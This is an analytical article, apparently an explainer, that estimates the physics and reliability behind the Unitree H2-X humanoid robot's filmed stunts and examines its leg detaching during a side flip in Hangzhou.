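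All these results come from the G1. The H2 is 1.4 times as tall and twice as heavy, so comparable poses need about 2.8 times the joint torque. Its strongest leg joints can exert 360 N·m, 3.2 times the 111 N·m in Wang and colleagues' model of the G1's knee. On paper, the H2 is therefore at least as strong for its size as the G1. But toppling from standing releases about 2.8 times as much energy, so a failed attempt is more likely to break something.

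### Why a flip needs no camera

None of the acrobatic policies described above uses a camera. Gao and colleagues' policy receives only readings from the robot's own body and a number that rises from 0 to 1 during the movement. It corrects the robot's balance throughout but receives no information about walls, people or the height of the floor.

This is enough because a flip depends mostly on the take-off. Once the robot is in the air, its motors can't change the path of its centre of mass. They can only move its limbs, tucking them in to turn faster or stretching them out to turn slower. The direction of gravity, the rotation speed and the joint angles give the policy most of the information it needs to do that. The only thing outside the robot that matters is the floor, which on a level stage is at the same height as in training.

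A flip goes wrong quickly if the floor isn't where the policy expects it. If the robot raises its centre of mass by 30 cm and makes one full turn, it is airborne for about half a second, long enough for the policy to send about 25 sets of commands. If the landing spot is 5 cm lower than the take-off, the feet touch down about 20 milliseconds late, and the body turns a further 14° in that time. A good policy might still save the landing, but a camera could let it detect the lower floor and prepare.

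### What a kick at a moving attacker would need

A tracking policy can make a robot kick well, but something else has to decide whether to kick, when to do it and where to aim.

The first requirement is perception, which some humanoids already use for simpler tasks. In *Learn Weightlessness* (2026), a G1 learned to sit and lie down using its laser scanner to measure the height of the surfaces around it. Liao and colleagues made a G1 avoid obstacles, but a motion-capture system in the room, not the robot's own sensors, located them, and a computer outside the robot planned its movements. Football is closer to the kicking a fight requires, and both *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) and *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) use perception to guide the robot's actions. An attacker is still much harder to handle than a ball, because an attacker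 can dodge, feint or hide a knife.

Timing a kick against a moving attacker is harder than choreographed fights make it look. If a kick takes 0.4 seconds to reach full extension, an attacker approaching at 2 m/s moves 80 cm in that time. A delay of 0.1 seconds in the camera and software adds 20 cm. The robot therefore has to aim at where the attacker will be and correct its aim during the kick if he changes direction, which a policy that only replays a recording can't do.

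The robot also has to choose between kicking, blocking, stepping back and doing nothing. Ma and colleagues' policy might help, because it can follow movements that it receives live. In principle, a program that watches the scene and generates the movements could replace the performer in the sensor suit. Switching between skills is also difficult. Liao and colleagues built a second controller that combines several learned movements, and found that it often got stuck in its current skill when the next one was too different. Whether any program could reliably tell an attacker from a friend is a separate and harder question.

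Finally, the robot has to keep its balance when a kick lands. Suppose a 70 kg robot kicks a person, and 5 kg of its leg is moving at 8 m/s when the foot hits and stops. The impact changes the whole robot's speed by 5 × 8 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.6 m/s while it is standing on one leg. The sideways and forward pushes in Wang and colleagues' training went up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, so a solid hit would be at or beyond the limit of what their policy was trained to handle. A robot trained to lean into the blow could lose its balance if it missed. Its training would have to include hits, misses and glancing blows against a simulated body that moves and gives way like a real one.

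A parked car is a much easier target than an opponent in a fight. Engineers can measure the distance, put a door of the right stiffness in the simulator and train the robot to kick it. The robot could therefore have performed the kick in the H2-X video without any of the abilities a fight would require.

### Where the method breaks

Hard landings show the gap between simulation and reality most clearly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most of the real robot's failures happened during these landings, in movements that worked reliably in simulation. The knees had to brake so hard that the motors drew too much current or the battery voltage dropped, and the safety systems shut the robot down even though it was still balanced and following the recording.

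The researchers had already added a penalty for violent braking at the knees. If a knee brakes with 100 N·m while turning at 10 radians a second, it absorbs 1,000 watts. The penalty applies only to power above 150 watts, so it is 10 × (850 ÷ 500)² ≈ 29 points, almost six times the reward for perfect tracking at that step. The most acrobatic movements became stable only with this penalty, but it didn't prevent every shutdown.

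Motors weaken as they heat up during a performance, and this alone can make a flip that worked in the morning rehearsal fail in the afternoon. When a motor's copper windings are 50 °C hotter, their resistance is about a fifth higher, so they produce a fifth more heat for the same current. The magnets also weaken with heat, and a motor may automatically reduce its power to prevent damage. Varying motor strength during training helps, but a range of 20% either way may not cover the robot's condition at the end of a long show.

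Wear is similar but slower. Ma and colleagues varied the zero position of each joint by 0.01 radians, about half a degree. A worn gear or slipping fastener can easily shift a joint by more than that. Breakage is a bigger omission, because common simulators treat the robot's limbs as rigid parts that never crack or come loose. The reward may penalise a landing for high torque or a poor pose, but it doesn't account for the stress on a shin or a bolt. A policy can therefore learn a landing that scores well but slowly destroys the leg.

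Training with a range of friction values prepares the robot for polished or dusty floors, but not for a surface that sinks. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) tested a G1 on a soft mattress, which it had never encountered in training. The robot could still squat with both feet planted, but the paper concluded that stable walking would need dedicated training. A flip would be even harder, since a soft surface absorbs part of the push at take-off and tilts under the feet on landing.

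Some policies can recover from these failures. *KungfuAthleteBot* trains tracking and fall recovery together, and its policy recovers in about 0.7 seconds. Recovery requires an undamaged robot, and it doesn't protect a person the robot lands on. Liao and colleagues note that policies trained by reinforcement learning often make erratic movements once a robot has fallen or something is holding it, because they were not trained for those situations. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* kept its G1 attached to an overhead frame throughout its tests, even though every movement had been checked in simulation first.

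## The forces in lifting a car and landing from four metres

Lifting the car and jumping from the platform take strength as well as training, and basic mechanics can give a rough estimate of how much. The estimates use the H2's published figures and an assumed car, so stronger joints or a lighter car would change all of them.

### Lifting the front of a car

When the front wheels leave the ground, the car turns about its rear axle, much as a wheelbarrow turns about its wheel. The car's weight, mg, acts at its centre of mass, a distance a in front of the rear axle. The robot pushes up at the bumper, a distance b in front of the axle. The two turning effects balance when F × b = mg × a, so the force needed is:

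F = mg × a ÷ b

Take a small car of 1,300 kg, with a = 1.54 m and b = 3.5 m:

F = 1,300 × 9.81 × 1.54 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 5,600 N

That is the weight of about 570 kg, which is about eight times the robot's own 70 kg but only 44% of the car's weight. The rear wheels carry the rest and keep the car from tipping sideways. Lifting the whole car would take about 12,750 N, and the robot would also have to balance it.

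Raising only the body takes much less force, because the wheels stay on the ground and the suspension springs keep pushing the body up. The force the robot has to supply starts near zero and grows as the springs extend. Suppose the axles are 2.65 m apart and the two front springs together lose 50 N of force for every millimetre they extend. Raising the body by 5 cm at the front axle, or nearly 7 cm at the bumper, reduces the springs' force by 2,500 N. At the bumper, 3.5 m from the rear axle, the robot has to supply 2,500 × 2.65 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1,900 N, a third of the force for a full lift. This might free someone pinned under the body, but not someone under a wheel. The reports do not make clear whether the front wheels left the ground in the video.

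Towing a car is easier still. Xinhua's *Can a humanoid robot pull a car?* (2026) reports that a 37 kg robot set a record in Beijing by towing a 1,434 kg car for almost ten metres. On a flat surface, the robot mainly has to overcome rolling resistance, which is typically 1 to 1.5% of the car's weight, or 140 to 210 N. Lifting the front wheels would take about 6,200 N if the car had the same proportions as the assumed car, so the record is not evidence that a humanoid can lift a car.

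### Could the H2's joints hold the load?

The legs have to support the robot's own weight of about 690 N and the 5,600 N from the car, so each leg carries about 3,100 N. The torque at a joint is this force multiplied by the distance between the joint and the line along which the force acts. A 360 N·m knee can therefore hold the load only if it is within about 11 cm of that line. Each arm carries about 2,800 N, so a 120 N·m elbow has to be within about 4 cm of the line.

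| Assumed lift | Force at the bumper | Force on each leg | Knee's greatest distance from the line | Elbow's greatest distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body raised 7 cm, wheels on the ground | 1,900 N | 1,300 N | 28 cm | 13 cm |
| Front wheels raised, 200 kg engine removed | 4,100 N | 2,400 N | 15 cm | 6 cm |
| Front wheels raised, complete car | 5,600 N | 3,100 N | 11 cm | 4 cm |

To support the complete car, the robot's limbs have to be nearly straight. The H2's thigh and calf together measure 1,045 mm. If they are equally long and the hip is directly above the ankle, a knee 11 cm from the line between hip and ankle is bent only about 25°. Straightening the leg from there raises the hip by about 2.5 cm, so the knees could hold the car up but hardly lift it.

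The H2-X could not crouch under this load, because with its knees 20 cm from the line, each would need about 630 N·m. The same problem occurs at much smaller loads. *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling* (2026) simulated a squat in which a humanoid's knee needed 75 N·m from a motor rated for 53. A linkage that let the ankle motors assist the knee reduced the peak by 32%, just enough to bring it within the rating. Unitree has not announced anything similar for the H2-X.

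Leaning forward takes load off the knees but puts it on the hips and waist. Unitree doesn't publish the H2's waist torque, but it lists about 220 N·m for the H1-2, an earlier humanoid of the same weight. A waist joint that strong could support the car only if the shoulders were within about 4 cm of directly above the joint. The wrists may be weaker still. Unitree lists about 30 N·m for the H1-2's wrists, which would allow an offset of only a centimetre.

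This leaves the robot standing upright with its arms hanging down and its hands roughly 0.7 m above the ground. The underside of a car's bumper is usually less than half as high, so the robot has to bend to reach it, and its joints are then too weak for the full load. A strap or bar fixed to the car, or a much lighter car, would solve the problem. A standard H2 could perhaps hold up the front of a complete car for a moment by a high handhold, but it probably could not lift one by the bumper. Raising the car's body partway on its springs is much more plausible.

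### Grip, balance and heat

Global Times describes the robot lifting the car "with its bare hands", so each hand would have to support about 290 kg. The simple gripper in Unitree's brochure can hold 5 kg by friction, or 20 kg if its fingers fit around the object. One of the company's more dexterous hands exerts 10 N at a fingertip. The robot would therefore need to hook a rigid part of its hand or forearm under the car instead of gripping it. It would also need to lift by a solid part of the car, since a plastic bumper cover can bend or tear off.

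The robot also has to avoid tipping forward. The car pulls down on its hands with about eight times the robot's own weight, so for every centimetre the hands are in front of the toes, the robot's centre of mass has to be at least eight centimetres behind the toes. Even if the robot can lean back far enough to put its centre of mass 30 cm behind its toes, its hands must be less than 4 cm in front of them, so in practice it has to put its feet under the bumper.

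The ankles may restrict it further. The H1-2 has two motors of about 75 N·m at each ankle. If the H2's ankles are similar and both motors can push in the same direction, the combined load must pass within about 5 cm of the ankle joint, well short of the toes.

Even in the right posture, the robot could not hold the car for long, because the 360 N·m is a peak figure. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) measures the "continuous-safe" torque a joint can sustain by increasing the load until the motor reaches a temperature or current limit. Unitree doesn't publish this figure for the H2's legs, but the arm's rated payload is a little under half its peak payload. If the knee has the same ratio, it can sustain about 170 N·m and would have to be within about 5 cm of the line of force to hold the car.

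At peak torque the motor would heat up quickly. Assuming 1,000 watts of heat and 0.3 kg of copper windings, the copper would warm by almost 9 °C a second, or nearly 90 °C in ten seconds. The H2's air cooling would remove little heat in that time.

In the video, the robot holds the car up for a few seconds, which is consistent with this limit, and Bianews's *宇树机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿，前一天刚演示踢凹车门* (2026) describes the lift as a short burst of effort. That may be long enough to pull out a dummy, but an injured person may be wedged in place or need careful handling. If a protective cutoff stopped a motor, the car would fall on the casualty and possibly on the person pulling them out. A rescuer would want blocks under the car before anyone reached beneath it.

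### Landing from four metres

A robot that drops from 4 m hits the ground at:

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 4) ≈ 8.9 m/s

That is about 32 km/h. If the robot weighs 70 kg, the fall releases mgh ≈ 2,700 joules. The damage depends mostly on how far the robot's centre of mass keeps moving down after first contact. Call this stopping distance d. Gravity acts through the whole descent, h + d, but the ground pushes back only over d. Setting the energy the ground removes equal to the energy gravity supplies gives F × d = mg × (h + d), so the mean stopping force is:

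F = mg × (1 + h ÷ d)

With d = 0.5 m, the force is nine times the robot's weight. With d = 0.05 m, it is 81 times.

| Assumed landing | Stopping distance | Mean force | Multiple of the robot's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff legs on hard ground | 0.05 m | 55,600 N | 81 |
| Stiff legs on a thick mat | 0.2 m | 14,400 N | 21 |
| Deeply bending legs on hard ground | 0.5 m | 6,200 N | 9 |
| Forward roll on hard ground | 0.8 m | 4,100 N | 6 |
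| Forward roll on a thick mat | 1.0 m | 3,400 N | 5 |

The peak force is higher than the mean, and would be twice the mean if the force rose steadily, like that of a spring. The height of the jump is uncertain. If the robot jumped from a single standard container, about 2.6 m high, the mean force over half a metre would be about 4,300 N rather than 6,200 N.

Landing from 4 m on bending legs would put about 3,100 N on each leg, the same as the car lift, but the legs can stay nearly straight during the lift and have to fold during the landing. If both knees resisted with their full 360 N·m while bending through 120°, or 2.1 radians, they would absorb 2 × 360 × 2.1 ≈ 1,500 joules, about half of the 3,100 joules released by the fall and the crouch together. The hips and ankles could absorb some of the rest, but probably not all. An H2 that tried to land on its feet on concrete would probably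 collapse or break something.

Most reports don't mention padding, but an X post reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Unitree unveils H2-X robot* (2026) describes the robot landing on mats, rolling and getting up. Mats would soften the impact a lot, especially in the first few milliseconds. The knees can cushion the body above them, but they do little to protect the feet and shins, which hit the ground first. Stopping a 4 kg foot and shin within the 5 mm that a rubber sole can compress takes a mean force of about 31,000 N, while stopping them over 20 cm of mat takes about 800 N.

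A forward roll mainly adds stopping distance. The robot's centre of mass can keep descending until its back is on the ground, and its arms, shoulders and back share the load with its legs. The roll can also use up the robot's forward kinetic energy gradually, which is about 300 joules at 3 m/s. A roll doesn't reduce the downward momentum that the ground has to stop, and it exposes the head, arms and battery to impacts, a trade-off similar to the one gymnasts and parkour athletes accept.

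### Why a strong robot can land badly

With a screw jack, a person can lift a car with very little effort, and the jack holds the car up without power because the weight cannot turn the screw backwards. For the same reason, it would be a poor shock absorber. A robot's leg has to push hard to lift and yield when it lands, and gears that help with one can hinder the other.

An electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, so engineers put a gearbox between it and the joint. Ignoring friction, a gear ratio of N multiplies the torque by N. It also multiplies the rotor's inertia, as measured at the joint, by N², which makes the rotor harder for an outside force to turn. Tripling the gear ratio triples the torque but makes this inertia nine times as large. *Booster Lab* (2026) uses the N² formula to make simulated joints behave more like real ones. Gears also waste more energy when the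 joint drives the motor than when the motor drives the joint, according to *The dynamic effect of mechanical losses of actuators on the equations* (2020). With enough friction, the joint can't turn the motor at all. A joint that an outside force can turn easily is called back-drivable. Raising the gear ratio reduces back-drivability faster than it increases torque, according to *Tello Leg* (2022).

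On landing, the knees have to start bending almost immediately. If a knee is 20 cm from the line of force at touchdown, it has to turn at 8.9 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 44 radians a second to keep up with the falling body. If the rotor has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² and the knee reaches that speed in 10 milliseconds, speeding up the rotor alone would take 44 N·m at the knee through 10:1 gears, about 400 N·m through 30:1 gears and 4,400 N·m through 100:1 gears. The gear teeth carry this load even if the motor's power is off.

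A joint with a high torque rating can still be too slow for a landing. FFTAI's *GR-3 Robot Specs* lists a knee torque limit of 366 N·m for the GR-3, another Chinese humanoid, which is slightly more than the H2's, and a speed limit of about 6.5 radians a second. The knee of the Booster T1, the robot in *Booster Lab*, is limited to 60 N·m but can turn at about 12.6 radians a second. The GR-3's knee would be better at holding up a car, but it is far too slow for a landing from 4 m on legs alone.

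*Magnecko* (2025), in its review of earlier designs, describes two common ways to make legs less rigid. One is to keep the gear ratio low, at 10:1 or less, and use a high-torque motor. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) chose 9:1 for a four-legged robot, and notes that landing impacts put heavy loads on gears. The other is to use a higher ratio and put a spring between the gearbox and the joint. The spring gives before the motor has to move, but it makes precise control harder.

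Software can help by making the joints softer, or more compliant, but it has to do this before the robot lands. A policy that sends 50 commands a second leaves 20 milliseconds between them, while a stiff landing that stops the robot over 5 cm lasts only about 11 milliseconds. The faster controllers at the joints can react during the impact, but they can't remove the rotor's inertia or the friction in the gears.

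Unitree lists "low inertia high-speed" motors for the H2. Low inertia helps with landing, but a fast motor usually needs a higher gear ratio to reach 360 N·m, which could cancel the benefit. Unitree lists neither the gear ratio nor the rotor's inertia, so a buyer can't calculate how much of a landing's shock the H2's gears take.

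## The fall in Hangzhou and the detached lower leg

The H2-X that fell at the Hangzhou conference on 22 October was attempting a side flip, a much gentler move than a jump from four metres.

### What the footage shows

观察者网 gives the fullest description of the footage. A white robot performing kung fu moves on black mats comes down from a side flip, can't steady itself and falls to one side. One lower leg then comes off at the joint and drops onto the mat. Bianews describes the same events, and Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) also relies on footage circulating online. None of these reports quotes a witness or an engineer, so they may all be describing the same clip.

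TechWeb's *宇树H2-X人形机器人侧空翻表演时腿部脱落，官方暂未回应* (2026) adds two less certain details. It identifies the leg as the right one, while the other three articles say only that the robot lost a leg or part of one. It also cites unnamed reports of what looked like sparks at the knee during the fall. The other articles don't mention sparks.

Sparks would not be surprising. The ankle motors need power, so live cables presumably run past the knee, and tearing one can cause a spark. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes another Chinese robot that gave off a shower of sparks in August after hitting a wall and falling on its back. But scraping metal or a reflection could look much the same on video. If the sparks came from torn cables, they resulted from the leg coming off and don't explain why it did.

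The kind of flip the robot attempted is also unclear. These reports use the Chinese term 侧空翻, which in the martial art of wushu usually means an aerial cartwheel, a sideways turn without hands that lands on one foot and then the other. A single leg therefore takes the first impact, whereas both feet can land together in a side somersault.

### Unitree's response

Unitree had not commented publicly by the evening of 25 October, and did not reply when Global Times contacted it that day. Later coverage has not included an explanation from the company. It is unclear whether Unitree has repaired the robot or had an H2-X repeat the flip in public.

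Three days is a short time to investigate a mechanical failure, so Unitree's early silence is weak evidence about the cause. The company could have answered simpler questions at once, such as whether the robot was a prototype and whether it had landed the flip in rehearsal.

Some reports mention Wang Xingxing's remarks at the conference alongside the accident. TechWeb says the fall confirms his point that a real robot may not carry out an AI model's commands accurately. But Wang was discussing why robots are not yet ready for everyday work, and none of the reports suggests that he was explaining the fall. His remarks could apply to a missed landing but have little to do with why a leg would come off.

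### Two separate failures

The missed landing appears to have been a control failure, while the detached leg was a structural failure. Either kind of failure can occur without the other.

A missed landing is fairly ordinary. If the H2-X was about as reliable as the smaller G1 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, it would fail between one in 25 and one in five acrobatic attempts. Unitree has not published a success rate for the H2-X, which is new, taller than the G1 and probably heavier.

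In the G1 tests, electrical safety shutdowns caused most of the robot's failures on hard landings. A shutdown may also have caused the fall in Hangzhou, though the press did not mention this possibility. If so, the H2-X would have gone limp on landing and toppled over, which an audience could easily mistake for poor balance.

The mats are another possible cause, since a robot that had practised on a hard floor might land at the wrong angle on a soft one. Unitree may well have rehearsed on the same mats, but the reports don't cover this.

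Unitree's method of controlling the robot is unclear, as it was in the launch video. The robot was most likely running a stored routine, since a flip on an empty mat requires no decisions. If a performer in a sensor suit was guiding it live, a poor take-off by the performer or a lost radio signal could also have spoiled the landing.

The structural failure may have caused the missed landing. According to the reports, the robot lost its balance before its lower leg detached, but a knee starting to give way inside its cover would also look like a loss of balance.

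### How hard the landing was

Suppose the robot weighs 70 kg, like the H2, and its centre of mass drops 0.6 m from the top of the flip to the moment its feet touch the mat. It lands at:

v = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.6) ≈ 3.4 m/s

If it stops within 0.1 m, the formula used earlier for the four-metre jump gives a mean force of:

F = 70 × 9.81 × (1 + 0.6 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 4,800 N

That is seven times the robot's weight, and the peak would be higher. A flip with a drop of only 0.3 m would still produce about 2,700 N. TechWeb's figure of up to several thousand newtons is therefore reasonable, although nobody has published a measurement.

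The fall after the landing may have been just as violent. When a 70 kg robot topples from standing, its centre of mass drops by about 0.75 m, which releases about 500 joules, compared with about 400 joules for the 0.6 m drop. TechWeb says the leg came off under the impact of the fall, so the landing may not have been what detached it.

### The causes suggested in the press

TechWeb collects the main explanations from other outlets and technical commentators, none of whom is known to have examined the robot.

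The first possible explanation is that a load-bearing pin in a leg joint snapped. A mean force of 4,800 N acting straight across a steel pin 8 mm thick, with a cross-section of about 50 mm², would produce a shear stress of about 95 N/mm². Hardened steel usually withstands 500 N/mm² or more, so even a peak of twice the mean force would leave a wide margin. A 4 mm pin has a quarter of the area, so its stress would be about 380 N/mm² on average and 760 at such a peak, enough to break it. The explanation therefore depends on the pin's size, which Unitree has not published, although a crack or manufacturing flaw could make a thicker pin fail too. It is also unclear whether the H2-X has a pin where the leg came off.

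TechWeb links the pin to the second suggestion, a sensor delay of a few milliseconds. At 3.4 m/s, a 5-millisecond delay corresponds to about 17 mm of travel. If the leg lost that much of its 100 mm stopping distance, the mean force would rise by 18%, from 4,800 to about 5,700 N, which a sound leg should be able to withstand.

The delay could affect balance more. A robot that rose 0.6 m would be in the air for about 0.7 seconds. If it made a full turn in that time, it would turn 2.6° in 5 milliseconds. With its centre of mass 0.9 m above its feet, the sideways error would be about 4 cm. This could matter in a landing on one foot, but Wang and colleagues trained their policy to cope with delays up to three times as long. A sudden, longer interruption would better explain the missed landing than a routine 5-millisecond delay. Neither would explain the detached leg by itself.

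The third suggestion is that light materials left the leg with too little spare strength. TechWeb says the legs "very likely" contain carbon fibre, but this is a guess, because Unitree has not said what they are made of. Carbon fibre is strong for its weight, but it tends to crack suddenly where many metals would bend first, and it is weak under loads that pull its layers apart. A lighter shin also helps in a fall, because it has less momentum of its own to lose on impact.

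The place where the leg came off weakens the carbon-fibre explanation. If a carbon tube had snapped partway down, part of the shin would probably have stayed attached to the knee. According to the reports, the whole lower leg came away at the joint, so the failure may have been in the screws, bearings, glue or metal fittings there. Those parts can fail whether the shin is carbon fibre or aluminium. The broader point about spare strength may still be right, since designers of acrobatic robots have good reason to save weight.

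The fourth suggestion is that people confused the torque a robot can exert with the impact it can withstand. The warning is sound, but TechWeb attributes a torque of 360 N·m to the H2-X, and Unitree has published that figure only for the H2. 凤凰网科技 made the distinction on launch day. The figure isn't new either, since New Atlas gave the same peak torque for the older H1's motors when that robot performed a standing backflip. Peak torque measures how hard a motor can turn a joint, so it doesn't indicate how firmly the shin is attached.

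### A sideways load on the knee

The direction of the force may matter more than its size, but none of the suggestions TechWeb lists covers it. The H1's knee has one degree of freedom, according to New Atlas, and the H2-X's knee probably does too. The motor in such a knee can only bend and straighten the leg. A sideways push on the foot doesn't turn the motor, so the bearings, the joint's housing and the fastenings have to resist it.

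Suppose the shin leans 25° to the side when the foot touches down and the mat pushes straight up with 4,800 N. About 2,000 N of that force acts across the shin. At the end of a lower leg 0.4 m long, it bends the knee sideways with:

2,000 N × 0.4 m = 800 N·m

This is more than twice the H2's maximum joint torque, but even a knee motor three times as strong would not help. A door hinge has the same weakness. It turns easily when someone pushes the door, but someone hanging from the handle can tear the screws out of the frame.

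The fastenings at the knee could have to withstand even larger forces. If they sit on two sides of the joint, 60 mm apart, a sideways load of 800 N·m pulls on one side and presses on the other with about 13,300 N each, nearly three times the force of the whole landing. A high-strength steel screw 4 mm thick breaks at roughly 10,000 N. A single screw of this kind on the side under tension would fail, but six would probably hold unless they had worked loose or their threads tore out of softer metal. Unitree has not published the layout of the joint, so these numbers only show how an apparently modest fall could break it.

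The hip would relieve some of this load because it can swing sideways. A force of 2,000 N at the foot would put at least 1,800 N·m on the hip, five times what the H2's strongest joint can exert, so the hip would give way. The knee would bear the full 800 N·m only briefly, while the leg's inertia and the hip's gears resisted the movement. The load could last longer if the robot's thigh was already pinned against the mat and its body came down across the lower leg.

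This could explain how a robot survives a jump from four metres on video and then loses a leg in a side flip. The jump releases nearly seven times as much energy as the 0.6 m drop, but a robot that lands straight and rolls forward bends its knees the way they are built to bend. A sideways fall can concentrate a smaller impact on one joint in the direction where it is weakest. The H2-X may also have lost a leg while Unitree was filming the jump, and the company may have left that take out.

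Bianews reports that Unitree had promoted the H2-X a day earlier as resistant to falls and impacts. If so, a sideways fall onto mats was a fair test of that claim, since a robot that works around people will sometimes fall sideways. Another humanoid also separated at a joint in August, when it broke at the waist during preparations for two robotics events in Beijing, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026).

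### How an investigator could find the cause

The video alone probably can't show whether the knee gave way before the robot lost its balance. If the robot stops over a distance of 0.1 m as it lands, the landing lasts about 60 milliseconds. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures only about two frames in that time, so a delay of 5 milliseconds would be invisible.

The broken parts and the robot's internal logs would be much more useful. Many robots record the commands sent to each joint, its actual position and its motor current. An investigator could match these records with the video and examine the knee under a microscope.

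| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The broken surface has a smooth area with fine bands | A crack had been growing under repeated loads |
| The broken surface is rough and the metal around it is freshly bent | A single impact overloaded the part |
| The screws are intact but their threads or holes are worn | The fastening had worked loose |
| A carbon-fibre part has split layers and frayed ends | That part failed, perhaps under a sideways load |
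| The knee stops following commands before the body tips over | The knee failed first and caused the fall |
| The battery voltage drops and several motors switch off | A safety system shut the robot down |
| The joints follow their commands but the body lands at the wrong angle | The take-off, the control policy or a sensor was at fault |

More than one explanation could be true at once. For example, a crack could have weakened the knee for weeks before an ordinary missed landing broke it. Maintenance records would help, especially a list of earlier falls and the dates when technicians last tightened the screws. The knee could also have been damaged during filming if the same robot kicked cars or jumped from the platform, but it isn't clear from the reports whether it was the same robot.

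Unitree would also need to test other H2-X legs. Engineers could clamp the thigh and push the shin sideways until something broke. If one leg broke at 300 N·m and nine others withstood 1,000 N·m, the Hangzhou robot probably had a defective part. If all ten broke at around 300 N·m, the design would be too weak for a robot that does side flips.

### Could the leg have been designed to detach?

Engineers sometimes design a part to give way. Some outboard motors have a cheap pin that breaks when the propeller hits a rock, which protects the gears. A ski binding releases the boot before the skier's leg breaks. A robot maker could likewise let a shin come off to save an expensive knee motor, then replace the shin in a few minutes.

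No report attributes such a design to Unitree. Showing that the lower leg is easy to remove would not be enough to establish one, because a manufacturer might make a leg removable for repairs or shipping without intending it to come off during a fall.

The best evidence would be a drawing, manual or test report from before 22 October that specifies the load at which the leg should release. That load would have to be higher than any load on the knee in normal use, including hard kicks and slightly crooked landings, but lower than the load that damages the motor or gearbox. Repeated tests should show the leg releasing at about the same load each time. The parts from Hangzhou should also show a clean release or one broken sacrificial pin, and a power connector that unplugged safely. Torn cables, bent housings or stripped threads would count against a designed release, as would sparks if they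 came from the cables.

Even a leg designed to detach might be a bad idea in a bodyguard robot. The robot may be cheaper to repair after a fall, but it couldn't stand up again to protect anyone, and if the leg detached too early, the robot could fall on the person beside it. A joint that slips under a sudden load and then locks again would protect the gears and keep the leg attached, although it would add weight and complexity.

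## What an edited video and a live demonstration can each prove

The H2-X landed its stunts on video, and a day later an H2-X failed a side flip on stage. The same robot could produce both results, because neither a video nor a live show measures how often a stunt succeeds.

If the H2-X really jumped from the platform without a hidden support, a genuine clip proves that its motors and joints were good enough to do it at least once. A robot that was much too weak would have failed however many takes Unitree filmed. But the clip doesn't show the attempts Unitree left out, and it can't rule out damage from the landing, since a cracked leg could look fine until the next jump.

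The audience at a live show sees only a few attempts, but the company can't discard the bad ones. The company still chooses the routine, the floor and the robot. In late 2025, six Unitree G1s performed flips at a pop concert in Chengdu after "repeated rehearsals", according to eHangzhou's *Elon Musk calls Chinese humanoid robots concert performance 'impressive'* (2025). If each robot landed one flip, the true success rate could still be as low as 61%, because robots with that rate would land all six flips about 5% of the time. Statisticians often use 5% as the cutoff for attributing a result to chance, and the bounds below use the same cutoff.

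### How retakes hide failures

Suppose a robot lands a stunt 70% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of failing ten takes in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so a film crew that shoots ten takes will almost certainly get a good clip and can make the robot look flawless. If the same robot has to perform five such stunts in a row on stage, the chance that it lands all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it would fail at least one stunt in about five out of six live shows.

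| Success rate per attempt | At least one good clip in ten takes | Five stunts in a row, live |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | almost 100% | 77% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 59% |
| 70% | 99.999% | 17% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.03% |

The H2-X video has at least eight scenes. If, for example, the robot succeeded at each stunt 70% of the time, a crew would need about 11 attempts on average to film eight successful stunts, but the robot would have less than a 6% chance of performing all eight in one continuous take.

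Real attempts are not fully independent. Engineers can improve the control policy between takes, which raises the success rate, while heat and wear lower it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that *ASAP* reported overheating and damaged robots during recordings of highly dynamic movements.

Retakes also can't produce a stunt that the robot is incapable of. Memmesheimer and Behnke (2026), in *Sample, Simulate, Select*, tested something similar in simulation. An AI model generated eight versions of a movement from each of 200 short descriptions, and a simulated G1 tried them all. The robot stayed upright for 83.5% of the descriptions when the researchers used the first version, and for 89.5% when they picked the best of eight. If the failures had been random, eight tries would have brought the figure close to 100%. Instead, 21 of the 33 descriptions that failed at first failed all eight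 times. The comparison with filming is loose, because the eight versions were different movements rather than repeated takes of one, but it supports the idea that a genuine clip shows something the robot can do, even if unreliably.

### How much one fall shows

The fall in Hangzhou can't show whether the robot usually lands its flips or rarely does. A robot that lands 95% of them would still fail a single attempt 5% of the time, so at the usual 5% significance level, one failure in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from zero to 95%.

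The fall is evidence against very high reliability. If the H2-X failed only one flip in 1,000, it would have been very unlikely to fail in a single attempt.

These figures assume that the H2-X attempted only one flip, but Global Times and the other outlets that covered the fall don't report how many it landed that day. If there was only one attempt, a failure is ten times as likely from a robot with a 50% success rate as from one with 95%. But if the robot attempted 20 flips and only a fall would have made the news, the 95% robot had a 64% chance of falling at least once and the 50% robot was almost certain to. News of a fall would then be only about 1.6 times as likely from the 50% robot. A robot that failed one flip in 1,000 would still have had only a 2% chance of falling in 20 attempts.

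The robot lost a leg in the only publicly known H2-X fall. By the same arithmetic, an H2-X could still keep both legs in up to 95% of its falls. Unitree presumably knows how often the robot fell in rehearsal and what broke.

### Which performances become news

On 31 January 2026, IRON, a humanoid built by the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, fell on its face at a shopping mall in Shenzhen. IRON is about the same height and weight as Unitree's H2. It walked to the centre of a stage, turned to the crowd, lifted an arm and lost its balance. *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* (Ngo, 2026) reports that IRON had walked several times earlier that day without trouble, but that the fall became the top trending topic on Chinese social media that weekend. Someone who saw only the fall would have counted no successes in one attempt. If "several" means three, IRON succeeded in three of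 four attempts, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

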